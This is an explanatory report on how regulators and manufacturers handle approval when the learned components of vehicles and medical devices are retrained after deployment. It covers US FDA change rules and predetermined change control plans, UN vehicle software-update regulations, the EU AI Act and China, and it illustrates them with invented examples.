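# Recertifying systems whose learned components are retrained after deployment

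## What an approval covers and why retraining disturbs it

Cars that brake for pedestrians and medical devices that read scans often combine code written by engineers with a machine-learning model trained on examples. Before such a product goes on sale, a regulator, an independent assessor or the manufacturer's own safety staff usually examines it against a set of requirements. When the manufacturer later retrains the model on new data and releases the update, the evidence behind the approval still describes the old model. Recertification means establishing again, after such a change, that the system meets the requirements on which its approval rested, whether or not a regulator issues a new certificate.

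The certified core is the part of the system that stays as approved from one update to the next, such as a car's braking logic. The perception component is the learned part that turns sensor data into statements about the world, such as "pedestrian ahead". Retraining replaces only the perception component, but regulators, assessors and manufacturers still have to work out how much of the approval holds after each update.

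### What a certificate asserts

Legally, certifying a product establishes only that a particular configuration, used for a stated purpose in stated conditions, meets stated requirements, not that the product is safe in general. For example, under US federal regulations (eCFR), an aircraft's type certificate includes its type design, its operating limitations and the regulations with which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) records compliance. The type design consists largely of the drawings and specifications that define the configuration. The regulations also strictly tie test evidence to that configuration. Once an applicant has shown that an aircraft or part conforms to its design, nobody may alter it before presenting it to the FAA for test, unless the FAA agrees.

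A type certificate covers a design, so someone must also certify that each item produced matches it. For cars in the European Union, the manufacturer does this with a certificate of conformity, which *Regulation (EU) 2018/858 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2020) defines as the manufacturer's document certifying that a produced vehicle conforms to the approved type and complies with the acts applicable at the time of its production. A software update a year later changes the vehicle after the point the certificate covers, so other rules must govern the update. Approval can also apply to part of a car, since the definition of type-approval on EUR-Lex (2024), the EU's legal database, includes types of system and component as well as types of vehicle.

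Industries use different terms for the purpose and conditions an approval covers. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorizes a medical device for an intended use. An automated vehicle has an operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, light and weather it is designed for. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone driving on mountain roads in a vehicle developed for highways. Even if that vehicle matches its approved design exactly, the approval does not cover how it will behave on mountain roads.

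### Locked, retrained and continually learning models

How a learned component relates to its approval depends on when the component changes. The FDA's 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, defines a locked algorithm as one that gives the same result each time for the same input and does not change with use. If the manufacturer never updates a locked algorithm, the model on the market remains the one the assessors saw.

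Offline retraining produces a series of locked models. The manufacturer gathers data, trains a new version on its own computers, tests it and releases it. That version stays fixed until the next release. A continually learning model keeps changing while in use, so an assessor has no chance to examine each new version before it is used.

The main distinction in the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* is between "learned" components, which are static in operation, and "learning" components, which change in operation. A designer may record data in service, train a learned component further and deploy the result, but each new version needs its own safety assurance. The FAA considers it impossible to qualify every version of a component that learns in operation, so assurance would have to address the learning process itself. The FAA treats this as a research topic that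 may require new regulations, including recurrent certification.

The FDA's vocabulary does not match this exactly. Its discussion paper describes a spectrum from locked to continuously adaptive algorithms, and divides adaptation into a learning stage and an updating stage, when the new version goes into use. A model with monthly releases shares features with both ends of the spectrum, because the same image gets the same answer throughout March but may get a different one in April. A manufacturer can correctly call the model "locked" during March, but the approval problem arises when the April version replaces it. From here on, this report deals mainly with offline retraining with separate releases, since it gives an assessor a definite version to examine.

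### An invented vehicle and its monthly update

The running example in this section is an invented vehicle with invented figures. Its certified core applies the brakes when the perception component, a detector that works on camera images, reports a pedestrian in the vehicle's path. The manufacturer retrains the detector every month and sends the new version to a fleet of 1,000 vehicles. For the update discussed here, the engineers added night-time images to the training data. They did not change the cameras or the operational design domain, which already included driving after dark.

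The change appears small. The braking software and the hardware are unchanged, and the new images are meant to improve something the detector already does. An engineer used to conventional software might expect the retraining to affect only the detector's performance at night, and so propose testing it only at night.

### Why retraining differs from a software patch

Suppose instead that the engineers had corrected an error in the braking logic. A reviewer could compare the old and new source code to find the changed lines, use standard tools to list the functions that depend on them, and concentrate testing there. This method can fail. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) notes that the trading firm Knight Capital lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete experimental code behaved unexpectedly. Still, the reviewer can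 start from the changed lines.

A retrained detector offers no such starting point, and the reason lies in how training works. Training is a search for the numerical weights, written θ, that make the average error over the training images as small as possible:

L(θ) = (1/N) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is one of N training images, yᵢ is the correct answer for it, f(xᵢ; θ) is the detector's answer, and ℓ is the penalty for the difference between them. When the engineers add M night-time images, the sum runs over N + M terms, and its minimum will generally lie at a different θ. The detector applies the same θ to every image, so its answer for a crossing at noon can change even though the engineers changed no daytime images. Minimizing the sum does not guarantee that answers that were correct before will stay correct. Abrecht and colleagues point out that standard penalties weight all examples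 equally, whereas in safety some cases matter far more than others. The average penalty can therefore fall even if the detector makes a few new misses in daylight, provided it makes a larger number of gains at night.

Sculley and colleagues at Google gave this problem its best-known name, "Changing Anything Changes Everything". They argued that if the distribution of one input to a model shifts, the importance and weights of all the others may shift too, whether engineers retrain the model in batches or let it adapt online. They extended the principle to sampling methods, learning settings and data selection, which includes the choice of night-time images. The paper drew on general experience with large machine-learning systems, and its slogan overstates its argument, which is about what may change. A retrained detector will probably agree with its predecessor on most images, but nobody can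 tell from the change itself which images those are.

To certify an aircraft, a designer normally derives detailed requirements from higher-level ones and shows that the detailed set covers what the aircraft must do. The FAA observes that a learned component's lowest-level requirements are the trained algorithm itself, perhaps a network with thousands of weights, and that no one can trace a weight to a higher-level requirement. Reviewers could compare the invented detector's old and new weights, find nearly every number different, and still learn almost nothing about braking.

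That leaves testing, where a single score is a poor guide. A new version can do better on average and still fail on cases that the old version handled correctly. Such a case is called a regression, or a "negative flip" in *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020). A toy example in *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025) compares two updates with the same net change in accuracy, one of which introduces three times as many regressions as the other. In the invented fleet, the new detector might miss a child half hidden by a parked van in the afternoon, when the old detector recognized the same scene. Abrecht and colleagues add that an average over many easy cases can hide failures on the hard ones, and that two networks with equal scores may have completely different weaknesses, none of them obvious. Predicting which cases will regress would help, but for language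 models, at least, no signal does this universally, according to the title of *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026).

Retraining the detector can also affect the certified core, even if the core itself is unchanged. Sculley and colleagues describe a model that has adapted to the errors in a badly calibrated input signal. When somebody corrects the signal without notice, the model gets worse. Something similar could happen in the invented vehicle. Suppose the core brakes once the detector's confidence passes a threshold that the engineers set by watching the old detector. A new detector that finds more pedestrians, but attaches lower confidence to each, would make the core brake later. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that one model's strong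 benchmark performance does not establish that the integrated system behaves correctly.

Retraining first damages the connection between the evidence and the product. The new detector may well be safer than the old one, but the test results on file are for a model that no longer runs in the fleet. So is the safety case, the structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2023) concludes that a safety case may no longer be valid after retraining, because it may be impossible to predict how even small changes in the data affect the model. According to the paper, current practice would then require a full assessment and a new safety case. The invented manufacturer would need twelve of each a year. The paper argues instead for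 effort proportionate to the size of the change. That is understandable, but the obvious measure of size, the amount of new data, is unreliable if, as the paper says, even small changes in the data can have unpredictable effects.

### Why freezing the model is not automatically safe

If each retraining puts the evidence in doubt, the manufacturer could stop retraining, which has the advantage of keeping the detector on the road identical to the one that was tested. But the approval also rested on conditions of use, and those can change even if the product stays the same.

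The FDA's *Digital Health and Artificial Intelligence Glossary* defines "data drift" as a change over time in the data that a deployed model receives, and warns that it can degrade performance. Its medical examples include shifts in patient demographics, disease trends and the way hospitals collect data. For road driving, Abrecht and colleagues list the seasons, ageing sensors, fashion and new technologies as sources of change. A detector trained mostly on summer scenes encounters people in long coats and hoods, its camera lens clouds over the years, and people start to ride small electric vehicles that hardly appear in the training images. Users can change too. Picardi and colleagues describe a speech recognizer trained on adult voices. Its performance is no longer assured once a child speaks to it, even though its weights have not changed since approval. They also note that shifts in complex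 inputs such as images are hard to detect, so a frozen detector's performance may decline for some time before anybody notices.

Freezing the model also preserves its known faults. Suppose reports from the invented fleet show that the detector misses pedestrians in dark clothing on unlit streets. All 1,000 vehicles will keep this weakness as long as the model stays fixed. Instead of retraining, the manufacturer could narrow the operating conditions, a remedy that Picardi and colleagues also consider, and keep the vehicles off unlit streets. This protects the safety case, but owners lose part of what they bought. It also works only for faults that occur under conditions the vehicle can recognize, so it would not help if the detector missed children half hidden by vans.

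Retraining is still not a dependable cure. Sculley and colleagues warn that a model can influence the selection of its own future training data. If the hypothetical vehicles sent back images only when the detector had reported a pedestrian, the pedestrians it missed would never reach the training set, and each monthly version would miss the same kinds of pedestrians. Engineers also have to mix old data with new, since a network trained only on fresh examples can lose what it learned earlier. The drift argument supports having some route for updates, but whether a detector needs a new version monthly or yearly depends on how fast its surroundings change, which only data from its own fleet can show. The FAA also sees the work of assuring each update as a limit on how often updates can be made.

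Both updating a system and leaving it unchanged therefore carry risks, and regulators can oversee the manufacturer's choice in three broad ways. They can require fresh evidence and approval before each significant change is released. They can approve a plan in advance and let the manufacturer make the changes it specifies without a new application, as the FDA does with the predetermined change control plan described in its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). Or they can hold the manufacturer responsible for the safety of whatever it releases and intervene if a version proves dangerous after release.

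## Deciding whether an update needs new approval

Before releasing a retrained model, a manufacturer must determine whether the update needs new approval. Under US medical device law, this depends on how the change could affect patients, while under vehicle type approval it depends on whether the approved description and test results still fit the vehicle. US federal vehicle law has no such approval requirement because manufacturers certify their own products.

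### Medical devices in the United States

Most moderate-risk devices enter the US market through a premarket notification, or 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. After clearance, 21 CFR 807.81(a)(3) requires a new 510(k) for a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device" or a major change to the intended use. The manufacturer may not sell the changed device until the FDA has cleared it.

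The riskiest devices need premarket approval, and under 21 CFR 814.39 their manufacturers must file a supplement for a change that affects safety or effectiveness, even if the effect is not significant. If the change affects neither, the manufacturer can describe it in the next periodic report. For changes to manufacturing methods, the FDA accepts a 30-day notice in place of a supplement. A manufacturer would struggle to classify retraining as a change in manufacturing method, even though training a model is a little like manufacturing it, because the retrained model behaves differently from the approved one.

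The 510(k) regulation does not specify how large an effect must be to count as significant, and the FDA regards this as useful flexibility. Manufacturers therefore rely on the FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017), which is not binding and whose examples concern conventional software. Its flowchart first excludes changes made solely to strengthen cybersecurity or solely to return the software to the specification last cleared. For any other change, the manufacturer considers whether it creates or alters a risk of serious harm that the cleared device does not already control, whether it requires a new or altered safeguard against such harm, and whether it could significantly affect clinical performance. If any of these is true, the change probably needs a new 510(k). Otherwise, the manufacturer documents its reasoning and makes the change without one.

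Whether an update needs a new 510(k) depends largely on the cleared specification. In one of the guidance's examples, a surgical robot stops moving when its two position sensors disagree by more than a set amount. If the manufacturer changes the settings so the instrument tip can travel further than the cleared specification allowed, it needs a new 510(k), even though its own analysis found the extra movement safe. If it changes the settings to avoid needless stops and the tip stays within the cleared limit, the change passes this step.

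A hypothetical medical counterpart to the pedestrian detector is software, cleared through a 510(k), that marks suspected bleeding on CT scans of the head. The manufacturer retrains it with extra images from older scanners, which the clearance already covered. The update is unrelated to cybersecurity. It might count as a return to specification if accuracy on those scanners had fallen below the cleared figure, but even then the FDA expects the manufacturer to evaluate the effects of the change, and the retraining may also alter results on newer scanners. A missed bleed can kill, so a new cause of misses could lead to serious harm. The update will probably also change the software's sensitivity (the share of bleeds it finds) and specificity (the share of healthy scans it leaves unmarked). The closest example in the guidance is an improvement to an algorithm that raises the alarm for life-threatening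 heart rhythms in intensive care. That improvement needs a new 510(k) because it changes sensitivity and specificity.

The manufacturer of the CT software might have to submit its update even if it considers a shift of a fraction of a percentage point insignificant. Under the guidance, once a risk assessment finds that a change could have a significant effect, good test results do not remove the duty to submit. The manufacturer can seldom rule out such an effect, because retraining leaves no changed lines of code to reason from. Read literally, the rule therefore requires a submission for nearly every retraining of a diagnostic model, unless the FDA has authorized a PCCP that covers it.

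Even when a change does not require a submission to the FDA, federal quality rules require the manufacturer to verify and validate the new design, approve the change internally and keep records that an FDA investigator can demand. Recertification, in the sense used here, therefore takes place either way, and the legal threshold determines only whether the FDA sees the evidence before the new version reaches patients.

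### Self-certified vehicles and the recall backstop

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own cars meet the federal motor vehicle safety standards and don't need federal approval before selling them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can test the cars afterwards. Updates follow the same pattern. TÜV Rheinland's *Continuous Homologation for Software-defined Vehicles*, a paper by a group of vehicle and testing companies, describes self-certification as letting manufacturers release hardware, software and AI updates while being responsible for validating them.

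Under federal law (49 U.S.C. 30118 to 30120), a manufacturer that learns of a defect and decides in good faith that it relates to safety must notify NHTSA and the owners and repair the defect free of charge. NHTSA can also order a recall against the manufacturer's wishes.

For a retrained model, this means that the manufacturer's duty to report an update depends on whether the old version had a safety defect. Suppose the invented manufacturer added night-time images because its detector kept missing people on unlit streets. If those misses amount to a safety defect, the new detector is a recall remedy and the manufacturer must report it as such, even if every vehicle downloads it overnight. If the old detector was not defective but could have been better, the manufacturer can release the same file without telling anyone. It therefore has a reason to describe repairs as improvements. The size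 of the change does not matter, and NHTSA learns of a regression in the new version only through complaints, crash reports or the manufacturer's own admission.

California also requires a permit from its Department of Motor Vehicles to test or deploy automated vehicles on public roads. The permit is tied to the operational design domain described in the application, and a company needs the department's approval before making a material change, such as driving in a new area or at higher speeds. The permit therefore restricts where and when the vehicle drives much more than which weights it runs. Retraining a detector within the same domain does not obviously count as material, so the night-image update would probably need no amendment. If the original permit had covered only daylight, the company would have had to apply before using the update to drive at night.

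### Type approval and UN Regulation 156

The European Union, Japan and many other countries apply UN vehicle regulations under a 1958 agreement and recognize one another's type approvals. *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), from UNECE, the UN body that administers these regulations, governs software updates. The European Union has made it part of its own type-approval requirements.

Under Regulation 156, an authority audits the manufacturer's software update management system, which is the set of procedures the manufacturer uses to assess, document and deliver updates. If the system passes, the authority issues a certificate of compliance valid for up to three years. The manufacturer then uses the audited procedures to determine whether each update requires it to ask for an extension, an amendment of the existing type approval to cover the changed vehicle, so the authority does not routinely approve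 every update.

The manufacturer must consider whether entries in the approved information package will need changing, whether the test results still cover the modified vehicle, and whether any change to the vehicle's functions will affect its approval. For every update, the manufacturer must also record the purpose, the systems the update may affect, which of those are type-approved, whether they still meet their requirements, and whether it sought approval. It must confirm in the record that the update passed verification and validation.

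India has a similar scheme. Under the *Interpretation Manual AIS 190 SUMS* (2024) from ICAT, one of the country's vehicle test agencies, a manufacturer may fix software bugs without contacting the approval authority, provided that the update process is safe and secure and the manufacturer documents the changes. If an update "may or will impact" the compliance of a type-approved system, the manufacturer must contact the test agency about an extension or a new certification before releasing it. As with "could" in the American device rule, "may" means that a possible effect is enough to trigger the requirement.

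Regulation 156 links software to approvals through the RX Software Identification Number, or RXSWIN. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156*, on a website that tracks UN vehicle rules, the "X" stands for the number of the regulation concerned, so a car's steering software carries a number for Regulation 79. One number represents all the approval-relevant software under that regulation. The manufacturer has to change it only when a modification leads to an extension or a new approval. If the invented manufacturer decides each month for a year that no extension is necessary, twelve different detectors can run under the same RXSWIN. An inspector can tell from the number which approval the manufacturer relies on, but would need the manufacturer's internal records to find out which model is in the car.

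Regulators are still adjusting this system. The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, where governments vote on UN vehicle rules, has adopted a revised "01 series" of Regulation 156 with no votes against, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2025). Related amendments cover cars that are no longer in production. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, they let a manufacturer obtain extensions for updates to registered vehicles without reopening the question of whether production has ended. This matters for retraining because a detector may be on the road long after the last car of its type left the factory. The amendments also add software numbers to the approval forms for a dozen regulations, including those on braking, steering and emergency braking.

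Whether the night-image update needs an extension depends on what it means for test results to "cover" a vehicle. On a strict reading, they cover only the software that was tested, so every retraining requires an extension. On a looser reading, the results still stand if the new version would pass the same tests. Manufacturers prefer the looser reading, and it has some merit, because type approval has always allowed small differences between vehicles of one type. But it requires predicting whether the new detector would pass, and the only sound way to do that is to run the tests again. According to TÜV Rheinland's paper, updates that do not affect safety-critical systems or compliance typically need no recertification. A pedestrian detector that triggers the brakes is clearly safety-critical, so the manufacturer could not rely on that practice and would at least have to repeat the relevant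 approval tests internally before deciding whether to seek an extension.

### The new UN rules on automated driving

Regulation 156 sets out how to handle an update, but not how safe an automated vehicle must be. The World Forum addressed this on 24 June 2026 by adopting the first international regulation for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the countries in the 1958 agreement six months to object, and the text becomes UN Regulation 185 unless more than a fifth of them do. The regulation therefore cannot take effect before the end of January 2027, and as of late 2026 it requires nothing after an update.

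Once the new rules for automated driving systems apply, deciding whether an update needs new approval will take more judgement than it does under older regulations. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the drafters relied more on the manufacturer's safety management system, the safety case, and monitoring and reporting in service than on strict tests with pass marks. An engineer can repeat a test with the new detector and compare the results, but somebody has to judge whether a safety case still holds, which takes longer and leaves more room for disagreement. *The UN GTR for ADS*, by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, describes the new rules as consistent with Regulation 156, which suggests that manufacturers will still make that judgement first, using their audited update procedures.

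In-service monitoring also needs more development. Connected Automated Driving's *After-deployment continuous assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2026), an article on an EU-funded project, calls safety assessment of vehicles in use "conceptual, not yet operational". A regulator who accepts a lighter check before release in exchange for good data afterwards is relying on data systems that projects like this one are still designing.

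The same vote produced a parallel global technical regulation under a separate 1998 agreement, to which the United States belongs. That regulation does not by itself change American law. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each country is expected to begin its own process to adopt all or part of the text, and must give its reasons in writing if it finds it cannot. Until Regulation 185 takes effect, fully automated vehicles in the EU come under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the EU's type-approval procedure for them.

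### The EU AI Act

Article 43(4) of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires a new conformity assessment when a system the Act classes as high-risk undergoes a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change made after the system goes on the market that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems or alters the system's intended purpose. Retraining is therefore not a substantial modification if the provider planned for it in the initial assessment, or if it affects neither compliance nor intended purpose.

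Article 43(4) also contains an express exemption for systems that continue to learn after going on the market. Changes to these systems do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation at the initial assessment. The recitals explain continued learning as automatic adaptation, which is a poor description of separate monthly releases. A manufacturer that retrains offline would therefore do better to rely on the definition of substantial modification in Article 3(23), which already excludes changes planned in the initial assessment. Under either provision, the plan has to be specific enough for an assessor to have examined it, and "we will retrain on new data" would hardly qualify.

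The Act applies its high-risk requirements directly to AI in medical devices that need a third-party assessment under EU device law. Device law separately requires approval from the notified body, the private organization that assessed the device, for changes that could affect the device's safety and performance. The Act leaves road vehicles to type-approval law. Its high-risk requirements do not bind car manufacturers directly, but the Commission must take them into account when it writes future vehicle rules. The substantial-modification test therefore does not apply to the invented vehicle's detector.

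The Act as adopted applied the high-risk rules to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing that date to 2 August 2028 at the latest, and a month later it proposed moving medical devices into the same indirect regime as vehicles. On either timetable, no device manufacturer has to apply the substantial-modification test in 2026.

### China

China requires manufacturers to file over-the-air updates with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology before releasing them. Under the ministry's notices of 2022 and 2025, a manufacturer can release an update once the filing is complete if the update does not change the vehicle's approved technical parameters. If it does change them, the manufacturer must first show that the vehicle still complies and, where necessary, change its product approval. Updates to automated driving functions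 at level 3 and above, where the system is in charge instead of the driver for at least part of the journey, need the ministry's approval.

This is the only vehicle regime described here in which the authority learns of every update beforehand. It is also the one in which the product's label matters most, since two cars with the same detector could face different procedures if one manufacturer sells its system as driver assistance. GlobalAutoRegs records that at the UN session of January 2026, China's representative described a forthcoming national regulation based on the UN draft, with additional and more detailed provisions.

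### The night-image update in each vehicle regime

The table takes the invented vehicle's update through each set of rules.

| Regime | What decides | Result for the night-image update | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal law | Compliance with safety standards; any safety defect in the old detector | Release without prior approval; recall procedure if the update repairs a safety defect | In force |
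| California permit | Whether the change is material to what the permit covers | Probably no amendment, since the operational design domain stays the same | In force |
| UN Regulation 156, including the EU | Whether the approved information, test results and functions still fit | Manufacturer assesses and records; extension needed if the approval no longer fits | In force |
| UN Regulation 185 | Probably whether the safety case still holds | No duty yet | Open to objections until the end of January 2027 |
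| EU AI Act | Type-approval law decides for vehicles | No separate assessment | No direct high-risk duties for vehicles |
| China | Level of automation; changes to approved parameters | Filing for driver assistance; ministry approval from level 3 | In force |

The same update could therefore reach American drivers overnight, wait for a ministry's decision in China, and in Europe need new approval or not depending on how the manufacturer interprets its own test reports. A company selling in all three markets will either delay every release until the slowest regulator has cleared it or run different detectors in different countries, which gives it more versions to test and monitor.

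### Repairs that wait

A low threshold for new approval leaves faults in devices and vehicles already in use while the regulator reviews the repair. Under the FDA's guidance, this delay affects the most valuable updates in particular. A change intended to significantly improve clinical outcomes, or to reduce a known risk, probably needs a new 510(k) because of that intention. In one of the guidance's examples, a manufacturer needs a new 510(k) to replace an infusion pump's single alarm for a blocked line with two alarms that tell the nurse which side of the pump the blockage is on.

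The FDA aims to decide on a 510(k) within 90 days of review time. A manufacturer that retrains monthly would have three newer versions ready before the FDA decided on the first. Under the guidance, a manufacturer may release minor changes immediately if it can implement them independently of the change under review. This helps with conventional software that has separate modules, but it does little for a neural network, where the same weights produce both the gain on older scanners and the side effects on newer ones.

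Whether delaying an update for review does harm depends on what the review would find. Suppose the invented fleet meets 50,000 pedestrians a month after dark, and the new detector recognizes two more in every 10,000 of them in time to brake. Each month of delay then means ten more late recognitions, or thirty over a three-month review. But suppose the fleet also meets 200,000 pedestrians a month in daylight, and the new detector is late for one more in every 10,000 of those. Releasing it would then add twenty late recognitions a month in daylight while preventing only ten at night. A review that caught the daylight problem would justify the three-month delay, but one that checked only the night-time results would delay the release and then approve a worse detector. The case for a low threshold for new approval therefore depends on how thorough the review is.

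In the United States, how low the threshold can be set depends partly on politics. In 2011 the FDA published a draft that would have replaced its 1997 guidance on device changes. According to the National Law Review, the draft caused such an uproar that Congress ordered the agency to withdraw it and start over. The FDA issued the resulting guidance in 2017, stating in it that it did not intend to make significant policy changes.

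### Small changes that add up

If the threshold for review is high, a manufacturer can change a system substantially through a series of small, unreviewed updates, even without intending to avoid review. The most important choice is which version each update is compared with.

Suppose the manufacturer seeks new approval only when the share of pedestrians its detector finds in daylight drops by more than one percentage point. The approved version finds 95.0%, and each monthly update loses 0.3 points in daylight while improving at night. If the manufacturer compares each version with the previous one, no update crosses the threshold, and after a year the detector finds only 91.4%. If it compares each version with the approved one, the fourth update is 1.2 points lower, so the manufacturer seeks approval.

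The FDA requires the manufacturer to compare each modified device with the one described in its most recently cleared 510(k), and to submit a new 510(k) when the cumulative effect of the changes crosses the threshold. The manufacturer must assess simultaneous changes both separately and together. The principle predates the guidance, since an earlier FDA text already referred to "the sum of the incremental changes". A new 510(k) should also describe earlier changes made without one, if they are of a kind that the first 510(k) would have covered. The FDA therefore learns of those changes, but only after patients have used the intermediate versions.

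Even with a fixed baseline, a device can drift over several clearances, because each clearance resets the baseline and can be reasonable compared with the last. The rule also works only if the manufacturer measures the right thing, since comparing overall accuracy with that of the approved version would miss a slow decline in recognizing children.

The safeguard is weaker in type approval because Regulation 156 has no explicit rule on cumulative effects. Its requirement to consider whether test results still cover the vehicle implies a comparison with the approved version, and a careful manufacturer would read it that way. But manufacturers interpret the requirement themselves, and the authority may not look at the accumulated records until it next audits the update management system. By then, a fleet with monthly releases could be some thirty versions past the one that was tested. US federal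 law lacks even this baseline, because the legal question is whether the vehicle on the road has a safety defect, regardless of how many updates it has had.

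## Getting future changes approved in advance

With a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), the manufacturer of the hypothetical CT software can avoid submitting a new 510(k) for each retraining. When it applies to market the device, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make and how it will test and release them. FDA reviewers assess the plan together with the device, and if they accept both, the manufacturer must follow the plan exactly.

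A plan is worth writing only for changes that would otherwise need an application. Yarmela Pavlovic, chief regulatory officer of the device company Medtronic, made this point at a panel reported by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

### From a discussion paper to a statute

The FDA proposed such plans in its 2019 discussion paper, which divided them into two documents. The manufacturer would state in one which aspects of the software it expected to change, and explain in the other how it would keep the changed software safe and effective.

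Less than a year later, in February 2020, the FDA authorized a device with a plan of this kind. Caption Guidance is software that helps medical staff who are not ultrasound specialists take images of the heart. Because it was the first device of its type, the FDA also wrote a rule for later devices like it, 21 CFR 892.2100. Under that rule, a manufacturer has to describe in advance the size at which a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and fix the metrics, acceptance criteria and analytical methods for testing the changes its protocol covers.

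Congress gave plans a general legal basis on 29 December 2022, when it added section 515C to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A manufacturer needs no new 510(k) or premarket approval supplement for a change that is consistent with a plan the FDA has cleared or approved. The changed device must stay within its intended use. If it was cleared through a 510(k), it must also remain substantially equivalent to its predicate, the device already on sale that the application compared it with. The FDA may impose conditions on a plan, including labelling, performance requirements and a duty to notify people if the changed device does not work as intended.

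Section 515C applies to all types of device, not only those that use AI, as the FDA explained in a webinar on its final guidance. In August 2024, the agency issued a separate draft guidance for devices in general. Lenz, Baumhardt and Javitt (2024), in *Indeterminate Change*, describe that draft as a further step in carrying out the 2022 law, which Congress passed to make it easier to change devices already on the market.

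The FDA published its guidance for AI devices as a draft in April 2023, finalized it in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. The reissued version is now in force. *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025) found that the 2024 text differed little from the draft in the changes it allows and the parts it asks for. According to The FDA Group, a consultancy, the agency used the reissue to remove references to Biden-era AI policy. The 2024 text had cited the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* and taken its definition of AI from an executive order. The contents of a plan seem not to have changed. The lawyers Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, describe a reissued guidance with the same three parts, decision flowchart and six example devices.

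The quality rules behind the guidance have changed more. Since 2 February 2026 the FDA's regulation has incorporated ISO 13485, the international standard for quality management at device manufacturers, in place of most of the agency's own text. The 2024 guidance therefore cites sections on design control that the FDA has since withdrawn. The practical duties are much the same, since the FDA considers the two sets of requirements substantially similar taken as a whole.

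### What the three parts contain

A plan starts with a description of modifications, which lists each intended change, the reason for it and how well the device should perform afterwards. The plan for the CT software might list retraining on images from older scanners that the clearance already covers, with a target sensitivity for those scanners and a minimum sensitivity for all the others.

The FDA considers several kinds of change suitable for advance approval. The manufacturer can retrain the device on more data of the same type to improve its performance. It can let the device accept the same input from new sources, such as another make of scanner, and sometimes add a limited new input, such as the patient's age. It can also adapt the device to a particular group of patients within the population it already serves, once it has enough data on them. Changes to the indications for use,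 meaning the condition the device addresses and the patients it is for, are generally unsuitable because the FDA finds it hard to judge in advance whether the device would remain safe and effective.

The second part, the modification protocol, describes the methods for making each change. The FDA recommends that it cover data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures.

Under data management, the manufacturer explains which patients and hospitals its new data will come from and how it will establish the correct answer for each case. The FDA calls this method the reference standard, and for the CT software it might be the agreement of three radiologists. The manufacturer also has to keep the test images away from the model's developers, and those images should generally come from different hospitals than the training images. Frequent retraining makes this separation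 harder to maintain, because developers who see results on the same test set every month gradually learn what improves the score, even if they never look at an image. The FDA therefore asks manufacturers who plan to reuse test data how they will prevent this.

The section on retraining identifies which parts of the model may change and what triggers retraining, such as a certain amount of new data or a measured drift. It also explains how the manufacturer will limit overfitting, in which a model learns peculiarities of its training data that do not hold elsewhere. If the manufacturer intends to change the network's architecture as well as its weights, it has to justify each architectural change.

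The manufacturer fixes the study design, metrics, statistical tests and acceptance criteria for performance evaluation before the new model exists. It has to test both what the change should improve and the specifications it should leave unchanged. The CT manufacturer, for example, would have to report results on newer scanners as well as the improvement on older ones. If the software controls hardware, the tests also have to show the effect on the hardware.

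Update procedures cover what happens after a version passes. The manufacturer states what it will tell users and how it will install the update, change the labelling and monitor the device in use. The FDA also asks whether there are criteria for returning devices to an earlier version, and whether the manufacturer will run earlier patients' data through the new model and tell patients and users about clinically meaningful differences. For example, a retrained CT model might find a bleed on a scan from last month that the earlier version missed. The FDA does not prescribe what the manufacturer should do then, but if the plan doesn't cover this possibility, each hospital has to decide for itself.

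The third part is the impact assessment, in which the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change, including the risk of unintended bias. The manufacturer compares the unchanged device to versions with one change each, explains how one change affects another, and describes the combined effect of all the changes. The FDA suggests a table linking every change to the methods that support it, so that a reviewer can see whether any change lacks a test.

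### How much to promise

The FDA recommends that a manufacturer's plan contain a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify and validate. One reason is that the number of possible versions of the device doubles with each change that can be made independently of the others. Three such changes allow eight versions, counting the original, and ten allow 1,024. No impact assessment could examine all 1,024, so a long list of changes weakens any claim about their cumulative effect.

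The manufacturer also has to say whether people or software will carry out each change. Somebody reviews a manual update before release, but an automatic update skips that step, as in the continually learning models described earlier. The FDA will consider plans for automatic updates but regards them as more complex, and it suggests that manufacturers set clear limits on how far such updates can go. These limits matter more when updates are automatic, because nobody would notice if a technically acceptable result looked strange.

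Updates can be global, with every device receiving the same version, or local, with versions that differ between hospitals or even patients. A local version can suit an unusual group of patients better. But a manufacturer that adapts its software separately for 200 hospitals has 200 versions to test, label and monitor, and each hospital contributes only a fraction of the data. The plan must state which local conditions justify a separate version. It also gives the expected frequency of updates, which can range from once a year or less to continuous.

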